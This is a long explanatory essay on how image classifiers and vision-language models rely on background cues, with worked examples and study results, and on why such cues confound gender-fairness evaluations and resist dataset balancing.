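# Background shortcuts in image classifiers and the difficulty of controlling for protected attributes in fairness evaluation

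## Classifiers, protected attributes and confounding

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns labels to images. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) examined four commercial classifiers, including Google's and Amazon's. These return labels for thousands of concepts, including occupations such as "doctor" and traits such as "attractive". Such labels can affect people's lives, so researchers test whether a classifier treats women and men, or people of different races, alike. They usually run it on photographs of each group and compare the results.

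Photographs of women and men also differ in background, meaning everything in the image outside the person or object in question. Smith, Farinha and colleagues found in *Balancing the Picture* (2023) that in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, men appear disproportionately often in sports scenes and women in kitchens and bathrooms. A classifier that responds to kitchens will produce different results for women and men on such photographs, even if nothing about the person affects its output. An evaluator can then mistake its response to the background for a response to gender.

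The same difficulty arises with vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. CLIP, for example, scores how well an image matches a text, and many chatbots now answer questions about images. The term "image classifier" can cover these models too, since they also take an image and output a judgment about what it shows.

### How training produces a classifier

To a computer, a photograph is an array of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each point. A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns this array into a probability for each possible label. Developers set the parameters by training, which MIT's *Introduction to Learning* describes as a search. They collect photographs paired with their correct labels and choose a loss function, which measures how far an output is from the correct label. For classification, this is usually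 cross-entropy, which for a single photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In the textbook's example, the classifier gives the label "guitarfish" a probability of about 40% for a photograph of a guitarfish, so the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. At 90%, the loss would be about 0.11.

Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all N examples:

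minimise (1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ the i-th photograph, yᵢ its label and L the loss. No term in the formula distinguishes the fish from the rest of the photograph. If a pattern of colour anywhere in the frame helps to predict the label, using it will lower the loss, and training will adjust the parameters to use it.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the animal is, and calls a feature useful if that number correlates with the correct label. Minimising the loss does not distinguish useful features that a person would recognise, such as a tail, from those a person would never notice.

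Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph almost invisibly, just enough for an existing classifier to mistake it for another class, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting photographs looked mislabelled, yet a new classifier trained on them did well on the original, correctly labelled test photographs. The faint patterns must therefore have carried real information about the classes. The experiment involved tiny changes to pixels rather than backgrounds such as kitchens and offices, but the same explanation applies to both, because a classifier can lower its training loss by using any feature that predicts the label, such as grass for "cow".

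### Shortcuts and distribution shift

A cue of this kind is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means, and fails once the pairing between cue and label changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate one with a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images that followed this pattern, but its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had been classifying by position. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller, so nothing in the data identified shape as the intended cue.

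A classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach. Similarly, one model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital from signs such as a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

Ordinary testing tends to miss all this. Developers normally split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, so the cows in the test part stand on grass as well. To expose the shortcut they need a distribution shift, a difference between the images on which they trained the model and those on which they test or use it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it as

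P(X, Y | source) ≠ P(X, Y | target)

where X is the image, Y the label, and P(X, Y) the frequency with which each combination of the two occurs. One cause of such a shift, in their scheme, is spurious correlation: a non-causal link between cue and label that holds in the training data and changes in the test data. Beery (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a set of MIT lecture slides, ties the two ideas together by defining shortcuts as features that correlate with the label in training but not under realistic distribution shifts. One of the cases on the slides is a classifier that was more likely to call a skin tumour malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

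Larger datasets have not eliminated shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that large datasets keep their systematic biases, and two papers from October 2026 still treat shortcuts as a current problem. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) calls them common in neural networks, and *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) names reliance on context as one of their usual forms in vision. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 recent vision-language models and found that such models are also susceptible. These papers don't establish how much a given classifier depends on backgrounds, which has to be measured.

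### Protected attributes and group comparisons

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, that should not be a basis for unequal treatment. Image datasets rarely record it directly. Instead, they usually record someone's impression of a stranger in a photograph, and for gender that impression usually takes one of two values. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) uses only the labels "woman" and "man" for the four well-known test datasets it studies, because most such datasets offer no finer categories.

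Some labels are even more indirect. Smith and colleagues, following earlier work, derived theirs from COCO's captions. Five people had described each photograph. A photograph counted as female if its five captions together contained feminine words and no masculine ones, and as male if the reverse was true. Of the 118,287 training photographs, 30,541 were labeled male, 11,781 female, and the remaining 64% undefined. "Female" in this dataset therefore means that the caption writers used feminine words. They may have chosen those words partly from clothing or setting, in which case the label depends on the person's surroundings before any classifier is applied.

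A fairness evaluation compares a model's outputs or errors across groups defined by a protected attribute, and the difference in the average output or error rate between two groups is the group gap. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, list the established criteria, two of which matter most here:

- Demographic parity: the output is independent of the protected attribute, so every group receives a given label at the same rate.
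- Equalized odds: the output is independent of the protected attribute among images with the same correct label, so error rates match across groups.

The fairness criteria an evaluator can use depend on whether a correct label exists. Hirota and colleagues ask vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?", which the models can answer with "Yes", "No" or "Unsure". No one can tell from a photograph whether a stranger is selfish, so there are no errors to count. Instead, they test demographic parity by taking the share of photographs of men that receive a "Yes" and subtracting the same share for photographs of women. For CLIP, they search a collection of images with a neutral phrase such as "A photo of a doctor" and measure how far the mix of women and men among the top results departs from an even split.

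### A worked example of confounding

Confounding mixes a protected attribute's effect with the effect of another cue that differs between the groups. In an invented example, a dataset contains 100 photographs of women, 80 in kitchens and 20 in offices, and 100 of men, 20 in kitchens and 80 in offices. A classifier assigns the label "manager" to 70% of office photographs and 10% of kitchen photographs, regardless of gender. It therefore labels 58% of the men and 22% of the women as managers, solely because their backgrounds differ.

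| | Kitchen photographs | Labelled "manager" | Office photographs | Labelled "manager" | Total labelled "manager" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women (100) | 80 | 8 | 20 | 14 | 22 |
| Men (100) | 20 | 2 | 80 | 56 | 58 |

Women receive the label 22% of the time and men 58%, a gap of 36 percentage points that badly violates demographic parity. But the rates are equal within each type of room, at 10% for both women and men in kitchens and 70% for both in offices.

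Switching to equalized odds would not help. If all 200 people are managers, the same figures are the rates at which the classifier correctly identifies managers, and the rate for women is still 36 points lower than the rate for men.

The general rule behind the table appears in Hirota and colleagues' analysis. In words, a group's overall rate is its rate against each background, weighted by how often the group appears against that background:

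P(label | group) = Σ P(label | group, background) × P

In the example, the first factor is the same for women and men, so the gap is how much the room changes the output (0.70 − 0.10) multiplied by how much the groups differ in how often they appear in offices (0.80 − 0.20), which gives 0.36. The gap would be zero if the classifier ignored rooms, or if women and men appeared in offices equally often.

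A gap between groups therefore depends on both the classifier and the photo collection. If half the women and half the men in the collection were in offices, the same classifier's 36-point gap would disappear. Whether to report 36 points or zero depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The 36-point gap may still matter to a woman left out of a search result because of the label, whichever cue caused it.

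Confounding can also hide a classifier's reaction to gender. Suppose the rooms in the 200 photographs are swapped, so that 80 of the women and 20 of the men are in offices and the rest are in kitchens. A different classifier assigns "manager" to 40% of the women and 70% of the men in offices, and to 10% of the women and 25% of the men in kitchens. It favours men by 30 points in offices and by 15 in kitchens. Overall, however, women and men each receive the label 34% of the time, so an evaluator who looked only at the group gap would judge the classifier fair.

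Smith and colleagues built a real counterpart to the classifier that ignores the person. They replaced the gendered words in COCO's captions with neutral ones ("man" became "person"), then searched the captions with a simple method based on counts of matching words, which therefore had no access to gender. Their measure of skew is zero when women and men appear among the top results in the proportions the evaluator wants. Over the top 25 results, the word-counting method scored 0.29 and CLIP 0.28. A random ranking scored 0.15, because small samples seldom match those proportions exactly. When the collection contained equal numbers of women and men, the scores were similar, at 0.25, 0.24 and 0.14 respectively. CLIP's score alone is therefore poor evidence that CLIP responds to gender.

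### Balancing, and the argument against it

The natural remedy is balancing: selecting or weighting images so that a named factor is equally common in every group. Equal head counts are not enough, as the example had 100 women and 100 men from the start. The room itself has to be balanced. Schrouff and colleagues define a weighting for training data that makes a label independent of another factor, and the same arithmetic works for gender and room in a test set. Each photograph gets the weight

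P(gender) × P(room) / P(gender, room)

The weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 for a woman in a kitchen and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5 for a woman in an office. The 80 kitchen photographs of women now count as 50, and so do the 20 office photographs. The men's weights are the same with the rooms swapped. After weighting, both groups receive the label 40% of the time, so there is no longer a gap between them.

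This works because the example contains a single confounding cue and the evaluator knows what it is. Real photographs may contain many such cues, including some the evaluator doesn't know about. Joo and Kärkkäinen argued in 2020 that a difference between groups may come from hair style or image background, and that controlling for every possible confounding factor will be very difficult because there are infinitely many. Hirota and colleagues make the fullest recent case, arguing that it is infeasible to annotate and balance features such as colour and background completely, and therefore to build a benchmark free of them.

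Even if the list of possible cues is endless, only a handful might matter, because by the product rule above, a cue adds to the gap only if it differs between the groups and the classifier responds to it. A gap that remains after balancing is also weak evidence of an unlisted cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) found that accuracy differed between groups even in balanced data with no association between group and label, because one group's images were harder for the model to classify.

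Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Image classifiers use backgrounds when they assign labels.
2. In the photographs that evaluators use for testing, backgrounds differ between groups.
3. A measured group gap therefore mixes the effect of the protected attribute with the effect of the background. (This requires that the backgrounds in premise 2 be ones to which the classifier responds.)
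4. Nobody can list all the cues that an evaluator would have to balance.

Conclusion: balancing a dataset does not isolate the protected attribute.

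## How much classifiers rely on backgrounds

The claim that image classifiers use backgrounds when they assign labels is easiest to test on animals and objects. An experimenter can move a dog from a lawn to a beach without changing the correct label, and no protected attribute complicates the comparison.

### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated the objects in photographs from their backgrounds and recombined them. They used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes that researchers have long used to train and compare classifiers. They grouped part of it into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, to make ImageNet-9, which has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. Annotators had already drawn boxes around the objects, and a program called GrabCut traced each object's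 outline inside its box. The researchers could then cut the object, or foreground, out of one photograph and paste it into another.

Some versions of the dataset contain only backgrounds, with the object replaced by black or a repeated strip of its surroundings. Classifiers trained on these images correctly classified about 40 to 50% of test images, against 11% by chance. A little of that accuracy came from the size of the replaced area, which is a clue to the object. A model trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly. Even so, backgrounds clearly carry information about the class. These results don't show whether a classifier trained on whole photographs uses that information.

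To answer it, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, a version they called Mixed-Rand. Accuracy falls on these images, but there are two possible reasons. The helpful background has gone, and the cutting and pasting has left rough edges and traces of the old surroundings. A second version, Mixed-Same, has the same defects but pastes each object onto a background from another photograph of its own class, so that a dog might land on a different dog's lawn. Comparing the two versions cancels out the damage from pasting:

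background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

The figures for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier design, show why the control matters.

| ResNet-50 trained on | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The two models lose almost the same amount of accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, 19.9 and 20.7 points. An evaluator without Mixed-Same would judge them equally dependent on backgrounds, even though one model's gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand is more than twice the other's. Across all designs tested, this gap was 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for those trained on the smaller set. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Training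 on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more images of the same classes barely changed it.

Two other results from the paper describe extreme cases. For 87.5% of foregrounds, the researchers found a background that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's, but they had searched for the most damaging one. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but few backgrounds came close to that.

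They also estimated that the classifier needed the background to classify about 35% of images correctly, meaning that it got these images right as photographed but wrong in the Mixed-Rand version. This estimate does not use the Mixed-Same control, so it includes some images that the classifier got wrong only because of the pasting, which makes the background gap a better measure of typical reliance on backgrounds.

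### Waterbirds

The pairings of object and background in ImageNet-9 depend on what photographers happened to capture. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled how often each object appeared with each background. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or land. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared equally often against both backgrounds.

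A ResNet-50 trained in the usual way reached 97.3% average accuracy with the test groups weighted to match the training data, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had classified every training image correctly, including the few birds on unusual backgrounds, so a developer could not have seen the problem from its training results. It had presumably memorised those few images without learning to recognise such birds in general.

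Sagawa and colleagues then trained models to minimise the loss on the worst-performing group. Combined with strong limits on how closely the model could fit its training data, this raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. A further adjustment for group size raised it to 90.5%, so the birds had been recognisable all along. But the method requires someone to identify the troublesome cue in advance and label the training images for it.

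Because the 95% pairing is artificial, it is unclear whether a model trained on ordinary photographs would make the same mistake. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the accuracy of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, on all four groups.

| CLIP's accuracy | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

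Accuracy is lower on the unusual background for both kinds of bird, by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. CLIP does better than the specially trained ResNet-50, which scores 60%, but the pattern is the same.

### CounterAnimal and the dispute over it

A classifier might misclassify pasted birds because they look odd. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead used unedited photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, ran one CLIP model on the photographs, and kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" set and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" set. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45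 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% against trees. Over the whole dataset, accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. That 30-point drop is inflated because Wang and colleagues had sorted the photographs by this model's errors. The 20 other CLIP models they tested give a fairer estimate, with drops of 9.4 to 24.2 points. Two early chatbots that accept images, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, lost 8.3 and 10.0 points on an easier version with 20 possible answers, though both got fewer than half of the easy photographs right.

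It is less clear that backgrounds cause these drops, because unedited photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. A flamingo photographed against the sky may well be in a different pose from one standing in water. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to identify which part of each image caused CLIP's errors. Their method divides an image into regions, hides each in turn and records how much the score for the chosen label falls. They count an error as background-driven if the regions that lower the score most when hidden lie mainly outside the animal.

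By this count, backgrounds caused 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, so errors caused by backgrounds made up about 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each set. Backgrounds would then explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

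However, the method probably undercounts errors caused by backgrounds. Suppose CLIP normally recognises a polar bear partly by the snow, and mistakes one on grass for another kind of bear. The missing snow caused the error, but the method can only trace errors to things that are in the photograph, so it would attribute this one to the bear itself.

Removing the background from both sets avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, which masks everything except the object. For some CLIP models, the gap between easy and hard photographs hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one and 6 for another. For those models, how the animals themselves look in the photographs must account for much of the gap. CounterAnimal is therefore weaker evidence of background reliance than its headline figures suggest.

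Agarwal and colleagues built a more controlled test, COVAR, by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes against 20 different backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs, with almost no loss for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. COVAR has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, so some of the loss may come from the editing. However, in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated how well the edits preserved the main object at an average of 4.86 out of 5.

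### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most of the tests so far treat a background as either matching or mismatched. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, asked how accuracy changes as the mismatch grows. They removed the objects from photographs, filled in the holes, and inserted other objects to make 953,862 composite images.

Their measure of mismatch comes from trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier holds a list of numbers, or vector, for each class, and classes that the model finds similar have vectors pointing in similar directions. For classes i and j with vectors u, the distance is

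distance(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. For each background, they then ranked the possible objects by their distance from the original object.

All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower at the 25 farthest ranks than at the 25 nearest, with an average loss of 14.5 points. Both groups contain only pasted images, so the comparison works much like the background gap. The average loss fell to 9.9 points after adjusting for the size and position of the objects and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others.

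The distances came from classifiers, which could make the measure circular when it is used to test classifiers. But model families that weren't used to compute the distances still lost 13.3 points of accuracy on average. The steady decline does depend on how distance is defined. When the researchers used a standard taxonomy of word meanings instead, accuracy first fell and then rose.

The effect also varied widely between backgrounds. For 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy rose rather than fell as the mismatch grew. Natural scenes caused most of the loss in accuracy, while roads, rooms and other human settings more often had weak or reversed effects. People are often photographed in such settings, so the average 14-point effect measured on objects may not apply to photographs of people.

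How much a classifier relies on the background also depends on how much of the frame the object fills. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, resized them and pasted them onto either their original background or a random one. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the strongest of their five main models, with the object in the centre.

| Object's share of the image | Own background | Random background | Difference |
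|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 points |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 23.6 points |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 39.5 points |

The same classifier can appear to rely moderately or heavily on backgrounds depending on how the test photos are framed, for example as portraits or as wide views of a kitchen.

Reliance on backgrounds has thus not disappeared from the models in these studies, but the studies provide less evidence about the newest systems. The model designs that Bersch and colleagues tested date from 2023 or earlier, and none is a chatbot. For chatbots, the evidence comes from the two early models tested on CounterAnimal and from *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, which found that more recent models are susceptible to shortcuts in general.

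### Whether more accurate models rely on backgrounds less

Whether stronger networks rely more on backgrounds depends on how reliance is measured. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) tested 32 networks. When the object was covered with a white patch, stronger networks still identified it more often. ResNet-18, a small network, did so for 0.9% of images, while a much larger network trained on around a billion images did so for 5.9%. When the object was kept and the background was replaced with white or a texture, stronger networks lost less accuracy. Xiao and colleagues found the same two trends on ImageNet-9.

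These findings are compatible because a stronger classifier extracts more information from every part of the image, including the object. It can therefore use backgrounds better while depending on them less. The test that replaces the background is more relevant to a fairness evaluation, because the concern is how much the output changes when the surroundings change and the person stays the same.

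Larger models generally do better on CounterAnimal. Among five CLIP models trained on the same two billion image-text pairs, the drop shrank from 20.0 points for the smallest to 10.6 for the largest. More training data alone did not reliably help, but carefully filtered data did. *From What to How* (2025) also found larger versions of CLIP more robust to misleading cues.

Agarwal and colleagues disagree that increasing model size is enough, because backgrounds cause a similar share of errors in large and small models. But a similar share of fewer errors is still a modest improvement. On COVAR's changed backgrounds, a small OpenAI model got 52.1% of images wrong, and backgrounds caused 14.0% of those errors, or 7.3% of all images. The most accurate model got 34.8% wrong, and backgrounds caused 15.9% of those errors, or 5.5% of all images.

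A more accurate classifier can even rely more on backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues compared a basic ResNet-50 with one whose training images had been randomly cropped, blended and otherwise altered, a common way to improve a classifier. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.1% to 80.3%. But for centred objects filling a quarter of the image, the gap in accuracy between the object's own background and a random one grew from 19.3 to 27.8 points. Accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how much a particular classifier relies on backgrounds, and an evaluator who wants to know has to measure it.

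Comparisons between kinds of model are even less reliable. On CounterAnimal, classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 7.7 to 20.3 points, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that they resist these cues better than CLIP does. *From What to How* found CLIP more robust than simple linear classifiers. Models tend to look worse on tests built from the errors of similar models, and Wang and colleagues chose their photographs by CLIP's errors, while the tests in *From What to How* included 50 misleading cues already known from ImageNet.

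### Context as legitimate evidence

Using the background is arguably often good judgment. People do it too, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, and may need to when an object is blurred. In experiments by Bersch and colleagues, models lost 12 to 16 points when objects appeared on plain backgrounds instead of in their original photographs. Even when models shown only a background gave the wrong label, they chose one of the 25 classes most similar to the missing object about 25% of the time, against about 3% by chance, which suggests that backgrounds are informative.

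The objection is right that context can be evidence. Whether a given cue counts as information or as a shortcut depends on whether its pairing with the label still holds where people use the model. A calculation based on Waterbirds shows the difference. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and a blurred bird's shape favours "landbird" by 4 to 1. If 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear over water, then seeing water multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 95/5, or 19. Assuming that shape and background are independent for each kind of bird, the combined odds are

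(1/4) × 19 = 4.75 to 1 in favour of "waterbird"

The probability of a waterbird is then 83%, so "waterbird" is the best answer wherever the 95% pairing holds. Where both kinds of bird are equally common over water, the classifier should ignore the background, and the best answer is "landbird", with a probability of 80%. How common each kind of bird is over water therefore determines whether the same classifier, given the same photograph, is using the water as information or as a shortcut.

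The calculation also shows that a background should rarely change the answer when the object is clearly visible. If the bird's shape favoured "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, the water would reduce the odds only to about 53 to 1, and the answer would stay the same. Yet in ImageNet-9, where people can recognise most of the objects, for 87.5% of them at least one background could make the model choose the wrong class, which is hard to explain as good use of context. Xiao and colleagues conclude that on these photographs their models appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do.

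Which description fits makes little difference to the argument about fairness evaluation. Premise 1 requires only that classifiers use backgrounds, and the controlled tests support that, though how much they use them varies widely with the model, the scene and the size of the object. A classifier that uses a kitchen as evidence for the label "cook" can produce a group gap even if the kitchen is good evidence.

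## How backgrounds differ between groups of people

A classifier's use of backgrounds will produce a gap between groups only if the groups' backgrounds differ. Researchers have directly measured a large difference in backgrounds between genders, but there is much less evidence for skin tone, race and age.

### Gender information in COCO and OpenImages

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao et al., 2022) measures how much a photograph reveals about the gender label of the person in it. It defines a gender artifact as a visual cue that correlates with gender, that a classifier can learn and that a person can interpret. The cue may belong to the person, like hair length, or to the surroundings, like grass.

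They trained a ResNet-50 to predict whether a photograph was labeled "female" or "male". Then they removed part of every photograph, and trained and tested the classifier again on what was left. If the classifier still beats chance, the remaining part contains information about gender. They used COCO, with gender labels taken from the captions, and OpenImages, another large collection, with labels from annotators who judged the people in the photographs.

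They use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen "female" photograph a higher female score than a randomly chosen "male" one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

| What remained of the photograph | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 93.4% | 81.1% |
| The person, on black | 92.7% | – |
| The background, with the person's shape blacked out | 79.6% | – |
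| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% | 63.1% |
| The person's silhouette, in white on black | 74.8% | – |
| The rectangle alone, in white on black | 58.0% | 62.2% |
| Three numbers: the average red, green and blue | 58.0% | 59.1% |

On COCO, removing the background lowered the gender classifier's score by less than one point, while covering the person with a rectangle lowered it by almost 23 points, to 70.8%. The person therefore carries far more gender information than the background. But 70.8% is still well above chance, partly because the rectangle reveals the person's size and position, which alone give 58.0%.

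To see what such a figure could mean for a fairness evaluation, suppose that backgrounds came in only two kinds, like the kitchens and offices of the earlier example. The AUC from knowing the background would then be

AUC = 1/2 + 1/2 × (share of women in kitchens − share of men in kitchens)

With 80% of the women and 20% of the men in kitchens, the AUC is 80%. An AUC of 70.8% corresponds to a smaller difference of about 42 percentage points. With that difference, the classifier in that example, which assigned "manager" 60 points more often in offices, would still show a gap of 25 points between men and women without responding to gender. This figure is only an illustration, because real backgrounds vary in many ways and a classifier may respond to features that differ less between women and men. But it shows that a background can reveal much less about gender than the person does and still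 confound an evaluation.

An AUC reflects how much information one classifier extracted from the photographs, which may contain more. The lower OpenImages figures therefore don't prove that those photographs contain less information. A classifier trained on COCO reached an AUC of 91.2% on whole OpenImages photographs, ten points higher than the one trained on OpenImages itself. Blacking out everything outside the box around the person also raised the OpenImages figure, to 89.6%.

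Unequal numbers of women and men do not explain the results. About 69% of the COCO photographs were labelled male, but when Meister and colleagues repeated the tests with equal numbers, the classifier's score on images with people covered by rectangles fell only from 70.7% to 69.4%. Some of the cues also carry over between datasets. With people covered in the same way, a classifier trained on COCO scored 60.7% on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages scored 57.9% on COCO.

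A more serious worry is that the COCO gender labels come from captions, so the setting may have influenced them. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Women also Snowboard* that caption writers sometimes call a snowboarder a man when the person's gender isn't visible. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) compared a similar set of caption-based labels with the judgments of annotators who looked at each person. The labels and judgments contradicted each other for only 1.4% of photographs, but for another 32.3% the annotators' judgments gave no single reliable gender, for instance because the person was too small. Guesses based on the setting may have somewhat inflated the COCO figures.

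### Sports fields, close-ups and objects

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023) provides a check that avoids the problem. The researchers collected labels for 35,347 people in photographs from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images from the web. Annotators judged gender from a picture cropped to the person, so that the setting would not influence them, and judged activity from the whole photograph. Sports made up 26.9% of men's activities and 5.1% of women's, while posing made up 21% and 42.8%. By the formula above, predicting gender only from whether a person was playing a sport would give an AUC of about 61%.

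Sport is also the most likely reason that three colour values predict gender in COCO. According to Meister and colleagues, many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up and have lighter skin. The average colour therefore depends on skin as well as background, so the 58.0% result does not measure the effect of background alone. Their classifier also associated city scenes with women and athletic scenes with men.

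In COCO, women fill 18% of the image on average and men fill 13%. Fatima and colleagues found that classifiers rely more on the background when the object is small, so the same classifier might depend more on the background for men than for women. The size difference is not universal, as Garcia and colleagues found no large difference between women and men in size or position.

To separate objects from the rest of the scene, Meister and colleagues gave a simple model only a list of which of COCO's 80 object types appeared in each photograph. The model predicted "male" or "female" with an AUC of 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the strongest signs of "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were among the strongest signs of "female". People wear ties and carry handbags, so the result does not measure surroundings alone. On OpenImages, with 599 object types, the AUC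 was 63.3%. The top ten signs of "female" there included shotguns, goats and ambulances, which is harder to believe and probably reflects a few photographs of rare objects.

An evaluator listing the cues that need balancing can capture most of the information in COCO's annotated objects with a short list. The 14 most gendered objects gave 72.1% by themselves, most of the way from chance to the 75.4% that all 80 gave. A short list would still miss some information, since even ten randomly chosen objects gave 58.0%, and COCO's annotations leave out lighting, rooms and everything else that isn't one of the 80 objects.

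### Removing gender from photographs

Some developers try to prevent unequal treatment by removing gender information from images before a model processes them. Meister and colleagues examined an adversarial method, in which one network learns to black out pixels so that another can no longer predict the gender label. They found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed came from the background and 23.2% from the person. On average, it blacked out about a fifth of the background.

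They describe this as 76.8% of the removed information, but it is a share of pixels. In a photograph of one person who fills 13 to 18% of the frame, deleting pixels at random would take more than 80% of them from the background. The method therefore appears to have removed pixels from people at a somewhat higher rate than from their surroundings. This is consistent with the AUCs, which show that most of the gender information is in the person. However, the method also erased much of the scene, which a model may need to recognise objects.

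### Cues present in the data and cues that a model uses

Meister and colleagues trained their classifier to find gender cues, and they state that an artifact in a dataset need not affect a model trained for another task. A classifier trained to recognise doctors or tennis rackets may ignore the same cues. Premise 2 concerns only what is in the photographs, but a gap between groups also depends on how the tested model responds to them.

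Burns and colleagues showed that models that caption images respond to such cues. They tested a standard captioner on COCO photographs containing roughly one woman for every three men. It used a word of the wrong gender for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. The remaining captions used either the correct gender or a neutral word such as "person".

A general preference for the more common word "man" could produce much of that difference, regardless of background. Two other results suggest that the captioner used the surroundings. It mentioned a woman in 64% of its captions about people with umbrellas, compared with 40% of the human captions. A preference for "man" would have lowered that figure, although the captioner may have raised it by using fewer neutral words than people did. In another test, the researchers covered one patch of the image at a time and recorded how much the probability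 of the correct word, "man" or "woman", fell. The patch that caused the largest fall lay on the person in only 42.8% of photographs, compared with 21.3% for a randomly chosen point.

Objects did not always affect the gender named in captions as expected. COCO photographs with kitchens show about 95 women for every 100 men, a high proportion for that collection, but the captioner mentioned only 59 women per 100 men in them. Its tendency to write "man" seems to have outweighed any effect of the kitchen.

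Retraining the captioner on equal numbers of women and men barely helped, and it still got the gender wrong for 33.8% of the women. Burns and colleagues suggest that women and men remained unevenly distributed across objects such as umbrellas, and they considered it infeasible to balance every such combination. The retrained model had also started from one trained on all of the unbalanced COCO dataset, which may have preserved biases it had already learned. Their own method trained the captioner to favor neither gender when the person was masked and to predict gender confidently when the person was visible. This cut the error for women to 13.0% and left the error for men at 4.6%. Part of the improvement came from using more neutral words, but the share of women described correctly also rose, from 46.3% to 57.4%.

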